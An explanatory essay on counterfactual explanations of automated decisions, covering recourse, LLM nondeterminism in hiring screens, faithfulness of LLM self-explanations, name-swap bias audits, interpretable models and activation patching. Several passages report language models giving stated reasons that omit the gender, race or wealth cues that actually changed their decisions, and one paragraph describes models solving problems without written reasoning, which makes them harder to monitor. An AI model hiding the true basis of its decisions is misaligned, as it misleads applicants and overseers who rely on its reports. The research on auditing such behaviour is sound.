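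De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that this problem affects even methods that use knowledge of how the inputs causally affect one another and allow for some uncertainty about the person. In their simulations, which kept the classifier fixed, recommendations failed more often as the trend in the data grew stronger. They propose a method that calculates what a person will need at a given future date, but it requires a forecast of how the person's circumstances will develop, which is much harder to get than a model's output for altered inputs.

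### Similar people with opposite advice

An explanation can also change abruptly when the person's data change only slightly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an explanation method "robust" if this does not happen. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, they prove that, for some models, no method that gives each person a single explanation can both be robust and always show people how to get the outcome they want when it is within reach.

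One of their examples is software that checks profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card. In a simplified version, the software accepts a picture if the person and the background differ in brightness by at least 10, whichever is brighter. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, and suppose users can change x by at most 15.

At x = 8, a user can succeed by raising x to 10 but cannot reach −10, which is 18 away. At x = −8, only lowering x works. At x = 0, both directions work. Suppose a method gives each user one number, which is positive if they should raise x and negative if they should lower it. The number has to be negative at −8 and positive at 8. If it changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a user at that point gets no advice even though either direction would work.

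The full theorem extends this to models with any number of inputs. For every measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and under mild further conditions, there is a continuous model for which no method can meet both requirements. The result covers SHAP, LIME, and counterfactual explanations if the recommended change is treated as the attribution. Counterfactuals always identify a helpful change when one exists, so for such a model they must change abruptly between nearby inputs. A user at x = 0.1 may be told that the background should be darker, and one at −0.1 that it should be lighter.

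Both pieces of advice are true, so the theorem shows that one explanation per person is sometimes too few, not that difference makers are missing or impossible to find. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of options, and "make the background much darker or much lighter" would suit both users. The conflict also disappears for simple models such as the original loan formula. With straight-line distance, each refused applicant has exactly one nearest approved case, and a small change in the applicant's data moves that case only a little. Where the two requirements conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize showing people how to get a different decision, which seems right for anyone who needs a loan.

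### Systems that answer the same input differently

The models discussed so far always give the same output for the same input. Many organisations now use language models to screen job applications or grade texts, and these models can give different answers to the same input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should in theory never vary.

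In practice, a model can give different answers when the same prompt is rerun. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment that ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

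The cause is that computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the chips also affect the output. Models that reason at length are especially sensitive, because an early difference can grow.

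Server load can therefore be a but-for cause of a rejection. "You would have got an interview if fewer people had been using the system" could be a true difference-making explanation, though a useless one for the applicant. Thinking Machines avoided the problem by writing software that always adds numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

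*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often language models that grade answers change their verdict on identical inputs. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had a flip rate of 13.3% at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% at zero. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one of 29 questions it was still 50% at zero. These figures come from small models and may not apply to the best current ones.

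Screening decisions also depend on things unrelated to the applicant, such as the order of the résumés and the choice of model. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four language models compared pairs of résumés, and all of them chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. Two of the models chose it less than half the time when it came first. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models disagreed on the final judgement for 39% of résumés.

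### Difference makers as changes in probability

If the outcome varies from run to run, one altered run no longer shows whether an input mattered. *HALF* (2025) changed only the demographic cues in résumés and found that Claude 4's decisions flipped in 9.1% of cases and those of a small Llama model in 37%. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how often the decisions would flip if the résumés were unchanged. A system that accepts a particular résumé 95% of the time will give different answers in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs of runs on that same résumé.

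For these systems, an input is a difference maker if changing it, with the other inputs fixed, changes the probability of the outcome. Finding one takes many runs. Suppose that a certificate would raise an applicant's chance of an interview from 50% to 60%, and that an analyst runs each version of the application n times. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates, i.e. its typical random error, is

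√((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n) = √(0.49 / n)

By the usual standard, the analyst wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The true difference must then be about 2.8 standard errors, so 0.1 = 2.8 × √(0.49 / n), which gives n ≈ 385 runs of each version, or about 770 runs to test one change. With 100 runs of each version, she would miss the effect about 70% of the time.

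Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. A rise from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560 runs of each version. Testing 30 separate changes for a 10-point effect takes nearly 12,000 runs, and even if none of the changes matters, one or two will probably look as if they do. A stricter standard that prevents this roughly doubles the number of runs. These tests are feasible for a company or an auditor, but hardly for an applicant who can submit only one application. A large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 90%, will usually show up within ten runs of each version.

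A change in probability also explains less about the individual case. Suppose the applicant is rejected in 50 of 100 runs without the certificate, and in 40 of 100 matching runs with it. The certificate would have turned at least 10 of the 50 rejections into interviews, but it could have turned all 50 if it also turned 40 of the original 50 interviews into rejections. The rates alone therefore imply only that the certificate had a 20% to 100% chance of reversing a given rejection. Rerunning the unchanged application would also give the applicant a 50% chance of an interview.

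An organisation can make its decisions steadier by taking a majority vote over many runs, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* also recommends. With 101 runs per decision, an application that succeeds in 60% of single runs wins the vote about 98% of the time, while one that succeeds in 50% still wins only half the time. The certificate then makes a large and easily detectable difference, but each decision takes 101 times as much computation. Software that always adds in the same order needs less computation than voting, but at temperature zero it only ensures that a borderline applicant gets the same answer each time. A trivial change to the wording of the CV might still reverse that answer.

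## Can a language model say which parts of its input decided the outcome?

An employer can give a language model an applicant's CV and covering letter and ask whether to interview them. The bank's loan form had separate fields for income, savings and debt, so an analyst could change one at a time to see what mattered. A CV has no such fields, so the analyst has to decide what counts as an input before looking for the one that made the difference.

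### Words, facts and concepts

The most obvious parts of the input to test are single words. An analyst can delete each word of a 400-word CV in turn, which takes 400 reruns. But important information often appears in several places. If a CV mentions a nursing degree three times, deleting one mention leaves the other two, so the decision may stay the same even if the model would have rejected the applicant without the degree. The analyst could instead replace words, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 20 million ways to replace just one, and most of them produce nonsense.

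An analyst can also vary facts, e.g. by changing "three years at a hospital" to "one year at a hospital", or vary what researchers call concepts. A concept is an attribute such as the applicant's gender, education or experience, however the text conveys it. Applicants mostly want to know about concepts, but these are the hardest to change cleanly. To turn a 54-year-old applicant into a 26-year-old, the analyst has to change the date of birth and the year of graduation, and then either keep the 30 years of experience, which makes the CV impossible, or remove them, which changes a second concept.

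Changing one number on a form leaves everything else unchanged, as Woodward's definition of an intervention requires. But almost any edit to a text also changes its length, style or what a reader would infer from it, so a different decision does not prove that the intended change was responsible.

### Asking the model for a counterfactual

Asking the model would be much easier. Researchers call a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer a self-explanation, and they call it faithful if it cites every factor that influenced the answer. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many explanations, so they can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision. That reason may not be faithful, but people can test whether it is.

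Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models for counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. They used very simple inputs to avoid the difficulties of free text. In one task, the model read a house's floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, then predicted whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers ran each model on all of them and knew which changes would flip a prediction and which was the smallest. They then asked the model to alter the description to flip its prediction, and gave it the altered description in a fresh conversation.

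The alterations usually changed the model's prediction, but they were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped its own prediction every time. On a scale where 1 is the distance between the two most different houses, its alterations were on average 0.42 larger than the smallest change that would have worked. When it had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Similarly, telling a refused loan applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of a million pounds doesn't show them how much more they needed to earn.

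When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, o3 overshot by at most 0.02, but only around 40% of its changes flipped it. In a task about people's incomes, the seven models' average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any of the three data sets.

Inconsistent predictions do not explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. The researchers found the predictions' difference makers by rerunning the models, but the models could not state them accurately, even with at most four inputs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, although the more capable of the seven did not clearly outperform the others.

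*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes to a text that would change their own classification of it. The study used ten open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the best current systems. Each model classified a film review or the relationship between two sentences, edited the text as little as possible to change its classification, and then classified the edited version. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This trend has to level off because the share can't exceed 100%, and the six doublings from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters would already add 72 points.

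They adapted this procedure from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy's *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). That paper found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the data set, and concluded that people cannot generally trust self-explanations.

In one of their prompts, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to name the key evidence and then edit it. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's classification less often. Someone who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

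### Supplying what the rejected candidate lacked

Rejections often cite something missing, such as a qualification or a type of experience. A simple test is to add the missing item and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026) ran this test on six small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, mostly films and people with short encyclopaedia-style profiles, so the results bear only indirectly on hiring.

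In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was given profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. It picked *Nootrukku Nooru* and explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*, even though the question was not about that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change the model's choice, nor did adding either sentence to the profile of a film that the model had not mentioned.

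The overall results were less clear. In one set of about 380 cases with three of the models, adding the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected candidate in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence did not, and only the irrelevant sentence did so in 7. The difference is statistically significant, but the net effect is only 18 cases, or less than 5%. After correcting for the number of tests, Rastogi found no significant effect with the other three models, or with the original three when they chose among six candidates instead of four.

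His strongest result concerned the irrelevant sentence. In 36 cases in the six-candidate version, the model switched to the rejected candidate when he added the sentence to that candidate's profile, but did not switch to an unmentioned candidate when he added it to theirs. The reverse happened in only 9 cases. The candidate that a model names as rejected is probably its second choice, and almost any change may be enough to tip a close decision. An employer who added a missing certificate to a CV and saw the decision change would therefore also have to try adding something irrelevant to check whether the certificate itself mattered.

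If adding the missing fact doesn't change the outcome, the stated reason may still be true, because the candidate may also have lacked something else. The family in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, for example, failed two housing rules at once. Reading the profile is a simpler check that catches some bad explanations without a rerun. In about 32% of the rejections that cited a specific gap, the profile already contained the supposedly missing item.

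Free text also makes it harder to record what a model decided. Rastogi's software at first recorded the rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17.1% of the answers he could check. If he had not corrected this error, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each concept in a question affected a model's answers and compared this with how often the model's explanations cited it. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 trials, the model chose the 54-year-old 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the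 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited the applicants' skills, traits and ages, but never their gender.

They define the effect of a concept as follows:

effect = average over alternative values of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same. For the nursing question, it comes to

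0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between a concept's effect and how often explanations cite it. The score is 1 if citation rates are exactly proportional to effects, and negative if explanations tend to cite the concepts with the smallest effects.

Matton and colleagues tested three models, all since superseded, on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. On the bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for the score of 0.75), so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

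Individual cases are more informative than the scores. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that it could not tell, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The mention of wealth had made the difference, probably because safety training teaches models to avoid stereotypes, but the explanations never cited wealth. A medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. None of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers (0.32), though all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

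A model's explanations can score fairly high despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect (0.37). They cited wealth only 2% of the time, although its effect was 0.28, and that omission matters more than the score to someone who suspects discrimination.

The method also assumes that an edit can change one concept without affecting the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are related. GPT-4o wrote the edited questions and occasionally made mistakes.

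### Is predicting a model the same as explaining its decision?

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a later study with the same lead author as the one on house prices. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions based on real records, and asked, for example, whether an employee was likely to leave or whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. A second model then saw a record that differed in one or two facts and predicted what the first model would say about it, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated what share of the prediction errors the explanation removed:

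share removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 0.06/0.20 = 30% of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of records from seven data sets, self-explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors, depending on the model. The 18 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information about the models' behaviour, and it comes from much stronger models than most of the negative results. But an explanation can help people predict a model's decisions without naming a difference maker. Suppose a model accepts applicants who have a driving licence and rejects everyone else, but its explanations cite willingness to travel. Most people with a licence are also willing to travel. An observer who reads the explanation will correctly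 predict that the model accepts an applicant who has a licence and is willing to travel. But if a rejected applicant adds "willing to travel" to their CV, the model will still reject them because they have no licence.

The test cannot rule this out, because many of the paired records differ in two facts, and in real data related facts tend to change together. Mayne and colleagues chose such pairs on purpose, because changing one fact at a time misses how facts combine, and artificial edits can produce cases that make no sense. Their choice is reasonable for testing how well an explanation describes a model's general behaviour, but it makes it harder to tell which of two changes mattered.

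A true difference-making explanation can also score badly. "With a driving licence you would have got an interview" may be true of one applicant but hardly help to predict decisions about applicants with different education and experience.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of the predictive value does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The share of errors removed fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. In all five families, the substitutes were at least 88% as useful as the model's own explanations. The models' own explanations were still consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

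In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, which showed that gender had made the difference rather than the principle it cited.

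According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), tests like these often overlook random variation in a model's explanations as well as its answers. Mayne and colleagues checked for this in two open models and found that randomness accounted for about a third of the remaining errors in one and a seventh in the other.

### Swapping the names on a CV

Since a model's own account can leave out what mattered, researchers can instead change the CV and see whether the decision changes. Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending them CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used the same method on language models, with about 110 real CVs from information technology. They varied the names to signal a black or white, male or female applicant, and included an instruction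 not to discriminate in every prompt.

The models treated the groups almost equally when given little more than a CV and this instruction. The researchers then added realistic details about the employer, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants with the same CVs. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed this gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured black and female applicants.

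None of the stated reasoning revealed that applicants' names affected the decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet favoured black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, changing the name changed the model's decision, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases. A few of these changes may have been random, but random changes would go in both directions and would be unlikely to produce a gap this large. So the name was very probably a difference maker for many of these applicants, and they would not have learned this from the written reasons.

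Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps, than in CV screening, where it can easily justify either decision. But models' need for such steps is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests of this. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The equivalent figure for earlier models was 6 minutes.

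Name swaps have the advantage that a name is easy to replace without touching the rest of the CV. Other signals are harder to isolate. In a second experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. Open models favoured applicants from the historically black colleges. The researchers had matched the colleges roughly by region and academic standing, but they acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and other things besides race. The experiment therefore shows that the college made a difference to some decisions, and it leaves some doubt about why. (Their main evidence that race was responsible comes from changing the models' internal computations.)

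Swapping details also tests only the factors that somebody thought to swap. An employer can test names, colleges and a dozen other factors on thousands of CVs, but will miss a preference that nobody suspected, such as one for a certain font or phrase. A model's explanations of its own decisions may help by suggesting more factors to test. Even if half of the reasons it cites are wrong, an auditor can check each one.

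### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, start from the explanation and change the decision to fit it. They distinguish incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. Their method deals with incomplete explanations in four steps:

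1. A helper model lists the concepts in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains its answer, and the helper notes which concepts the explanation credits.
3. The helper deletes all the other concepts from the question.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and this answer and explanation replace the original ones.

If the explanation of the nursing decision never mentions gender, the final decision comes from a version that omits the applicants' gender. Gender then cannot influence the choice if the helper has removed every trace of it.

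They first tried the method on quiz questions that came with a hint, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options. When a hint swayed the answer, the explanations mentioned its influence in roughly 23% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion lowered these rates to 2% and 0% for the hints that still swayed them. With the removal method, the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often explanations cited them as influences rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

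The gains were smaller on 100 questions about social bias. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations named different concepts each time it answered the same question, so the helper kept deleting different ones. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the number of influential concepts missing from the explanations fell from 12 to 6. These are all open models of modest size, and a more consistent model might benefit more.

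Comparing the two answers also tests the original explanation. If the decision changes after the deletions, the deleted concepts together made a difference, so the explanation was incomplete. If it stays the same, the credited concepts were enough by themselves, although some may have been unnecessary.

But the method could work badly for hiring decisions. An explanation of a rejection naturally focuses on the applicant's weaknesses. If it cites only a lack of management experience, the helper will delete the degree, the languages and the good references, and the model will then reject an even weaker CV. Luo and colleagues mainly have in mind information that should not influence the decision, and they acknowledge that deleting one concept can change the meaning of the remaining text.

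### Editing the text or changing the person

Asking whether gender mattered can mean asking what the model would have decided if the same CV had carried a man's name, which can be tested by swapping the names. It can also mean asking what the model would have decided if the applicant had been a man, with whatever education and career he would then have had. Answering that question requires a causal model of how gender affects people's lives, which nobody has for real applicants.

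Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LIBERTy* by inventing a world in which they know the answer. LIBERTy is a benchmark, or standard set of test cases, and one of its three data sets is about screening job applicants. Equations specify how characteristics such as gender, education and work experience depend on one another, with some random noise for each person. GPT-4o then turns each profile into a personal statement of about 300 words, following the structure of a real statement and including a few details about an imaginary author.

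To change the applicant's gender, the researchers change it in the equations and recalculate everything that depends on it, keeping the noise the same. GPT-4o then writes a new statement with the same structure and author details. In these equations, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and experience, so the new statement may describe a different degree and a different career. The benchmark scores explanation methods against the difference in a model's output between the two statements, which serves as the correct answer.

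The researchers tested eight methods on five models. One measure was how often a method correctly ranked the effects of two changes, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. The best method finds an existing statement that closely resembles the applicant's but has the alternative characteristic, then compares the model's outputs for the two. It scored 0.74 on average and 0.72 on the job applications. The method that asks a language model to edit the statement scored only 0.49 on average and 0.52 on the job applications.

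On an earlier benchmark, for which people wrote the edited texts by hand, edits by language models did better than searching for similar texts. The ranking of the methods therefore seems to depend on which of the two questions the benchmark tests. An applicant who wants to contest a rejection mostly needs to know how the model would have treated the same CV with one thing changed, and a poor score on LIBERTy is only a weak objection to using edits for that. It is a stronger objection to using edits to estimate how a hiring system treats men and women overall, because part of the difference in treatment may come from the careers they have had.

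Toker and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's predictions changed relatively little in response to changes in race, gender and age, which they attribute to training intended to reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks got a similar result for GPT-4o with short prompts, but found a clear racial gap when the prompt described a real employer. An audit of a hiring model should therefore use the employer's own prompt, because whether a candidate's name changes the outcome can depend on the prompt.

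## Would simpler models or inspection of the internals remove the obstacles?

Analysts have to swap names on CVs and rerun credit models thousands of times because they can't see from the model itself what would change a decision. A lender could avoid much of this work by choosing a model that people can read. Or someone with access to a neural network's weights could trace what happens inside it when it rejects an applicant.

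### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urges organisations to use interpretable models for important decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful or checkable. For example, it may use only a few inputs, or its score may never fall when income rises.

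Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. The imitation can't be perfect, or it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. Even when the two models agree, the imitation can be using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear imitation of the COMPAS risk score that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

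This objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual that an analyst has checked by rerunning the model. But Rudin also complains that explanations leave out too much, and counterfactuals can too. Her example is a heat map that marks the parts of an image a classifier responds to. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

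She also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Each extra input is another chance for a typing error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2% of forms with two entries.

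Being able to read a model can help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, and their most accurate models used only a few inputs.

### Reading every difference maker from a table

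One common type of readable model is the generalised additive model, which has the form

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

β₀ is a constant, and each function f converts one input into points. The functions can have any shape. In the original loan formula they were straight lines, but suppose a bank now uses steps, sets the constant to zero and lends at 43 points. An applicant has the following record, with money in thousands of pounds:

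| Input | Applicant's value | Points now | Most points possible | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 20 | 28 (45 or more) | 8 |
| Savings | 10 | 8 | 20 (15 or more) | 12 |
| Share of card limit used | 70% | 6 | 15 (below 50%) | 9 |
| Years at address | 1 | 0 | 5 (2 or more) | 5 |

The applicant has 34 points and needs 9 more. An input is a difference maker by itself if and only if changing it could add at least 9 points. Savings and card use are therefore difference makers, but income and years at address are not. This check takes one subtraction per input, so it took four here and would take only 100 for a model with 100 inputs.

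Combinations of changes are visible too. Together, income and years at address can add 13 points, so changing both would have been enough. Every change that would have gotten this applicant the loan involves savings, card use, or both income and years at address. Baron wanted people to have this kind of complete list.

A short decision tree is just as easy to read. Suppose a tree approves anyone with savings of at least 15, and otherwise approves only people who use less than half their card limit and earn at least 30. The same applicant can see that more savings or lower card use would have been enough, and that a higher income would not.

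Developers can also impose monotonic constraints, which stop the model from ever lowering the score when, for example, income rises. These help even if the rest of the model is unreadable. An analyst has to try only the most favourable value of each input, because if the highest permitted income doesn't reverse a refusal, no income will. Such a constraint would also have prevented the earlier case of an applicant who had to earn less to get a loan. (The smallest combination of changes can still take very long to find, even in a monotonic model.)

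### What readable models cost in accuracy

Additive models go wrong when one input changes the effect of another. The harder loan model, in which debt changed the effect of income, cannot be written as a sum of separate functions of income, savings and debt. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models perform worse on data dominated by complicated interactions but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, so they are harder to match.

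*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a modest gap between its black box, which had an AUC of 0.917, and an additive model trained on the same outcomes, which had 0.900. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, in which the model scores the positive case higher, so the black box would rank 17 more pairs correctly out of 1,000.

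The same paper offers a reply to Rudin. It turned explanations of the black box into predictors that were nearly as accurate as the black box itself. An organisation could therefore keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what an additive model would have shown. But these explanations are summaries, and a summary can be accurate for most people and wrong about an applicant whose income and debt interact.

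A second model can also introduce errors, a risk that someone reading points from a table doesn't run. While developing the software, the researchers found that the obvious way to read LIME's output reversed every explanation, so inputs that raised the score appeared to lower it. They fixed this and added an automatic test for it.

A lender that wants a readable model may have to try several kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. Two methods dominated at predicting quantities: explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For classification, such as predicting whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and standard measures of a data set's complexity were not useful for choosing one. Methods designed to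 produce very sparse models took significantly longer to train.

Tabular foundation models are a newer competitor. A bank normally trains a model on its own past loans. The developers of a tabular foundation model instead train it in advance on artificial data sets. The bank then gives the model past cases and a new applicant's data, and the model makes a prediction without further training.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tested one such model, TabPFN v2, on 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data. The model correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend in 74.8% of cases, with an AUC of 0.825. The paper measured these figures on the training data and did not compare them with a simple model's, so they give little evidence of how much less accurate a readable model would be.

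Foundation models of this type also create a new kind of difference maker, because they take past cases as inputs. An applicant could in principle have got the loan if one earlier borrower had repaid, but the applicant can do nothing with this information.

These results don't show how large the accuracy gap is for a particular lender, which would have to train both kinds of model on its own past loans to find out. Rudin's argument is very strong if the gap is close to zero. With a larger gap, some applicants would be worse off under the readable model, because a less accurate model usually refuses more people who would have repaid.

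### What a readable model leaves unsolved

The bank's table makes the computation trivial and contains no hidden patterns, but it doesn't guarantee that a single difference maker exists. If incomes between 20 and 30 earn 10 points, an applicant with an income of 25 and otherwise the same record has 24 points and needs 19 more, but no single input can add more than 18. The table at least makes it obvious that this applicant has to change two things.

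The inputs also still depend on one another. The original applicant could use 6 of their 10 in savings to bring their card use below 50%. This adds 9 points, but if savings below 5 earn no points, it also removes 8, leaving the applicant with 35 points and no loan. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from rules and names credit screening as a possible use, warns against treating its rules as causal thresholds without checks by experts in the field.

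Retraining can still invalidate the advice, but the bank can compare the old and new tables to see whose advice no longer holds. A readable model may also be one of many equally good ones, like the 78 points systems that Singh and Castillo compared.

A formula can be public and readable without anyone noticing what it implies, as happened with a risk score that labelled every man under 21 a future reoffender. Companies also may not want to publish their formulas. Rudin sees no clear way to profit from a model of three rules that anyone can copy. She considers this the main obstacle to interpretable models and thinks only policy can remove it.

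Points tables also have no obvious equivalent for a covering letter or a medical image. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but employers that screen CVs with general-purpose language models are using large neural networks. The alternative for these networks is to inspect their internals.

### Changing one value inside the network

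Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Their basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that part of a network produces for a particular input. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original input and record the output.
2. Run it on an altered input, such as the same application with a higher income, and record the activations.
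3. Run it on the original input again, but replace the activation of one part with the value from the altered run.
4. Compare this output with the first one.

If the output changes, the part lies on a path by which the alteration affects the decision.

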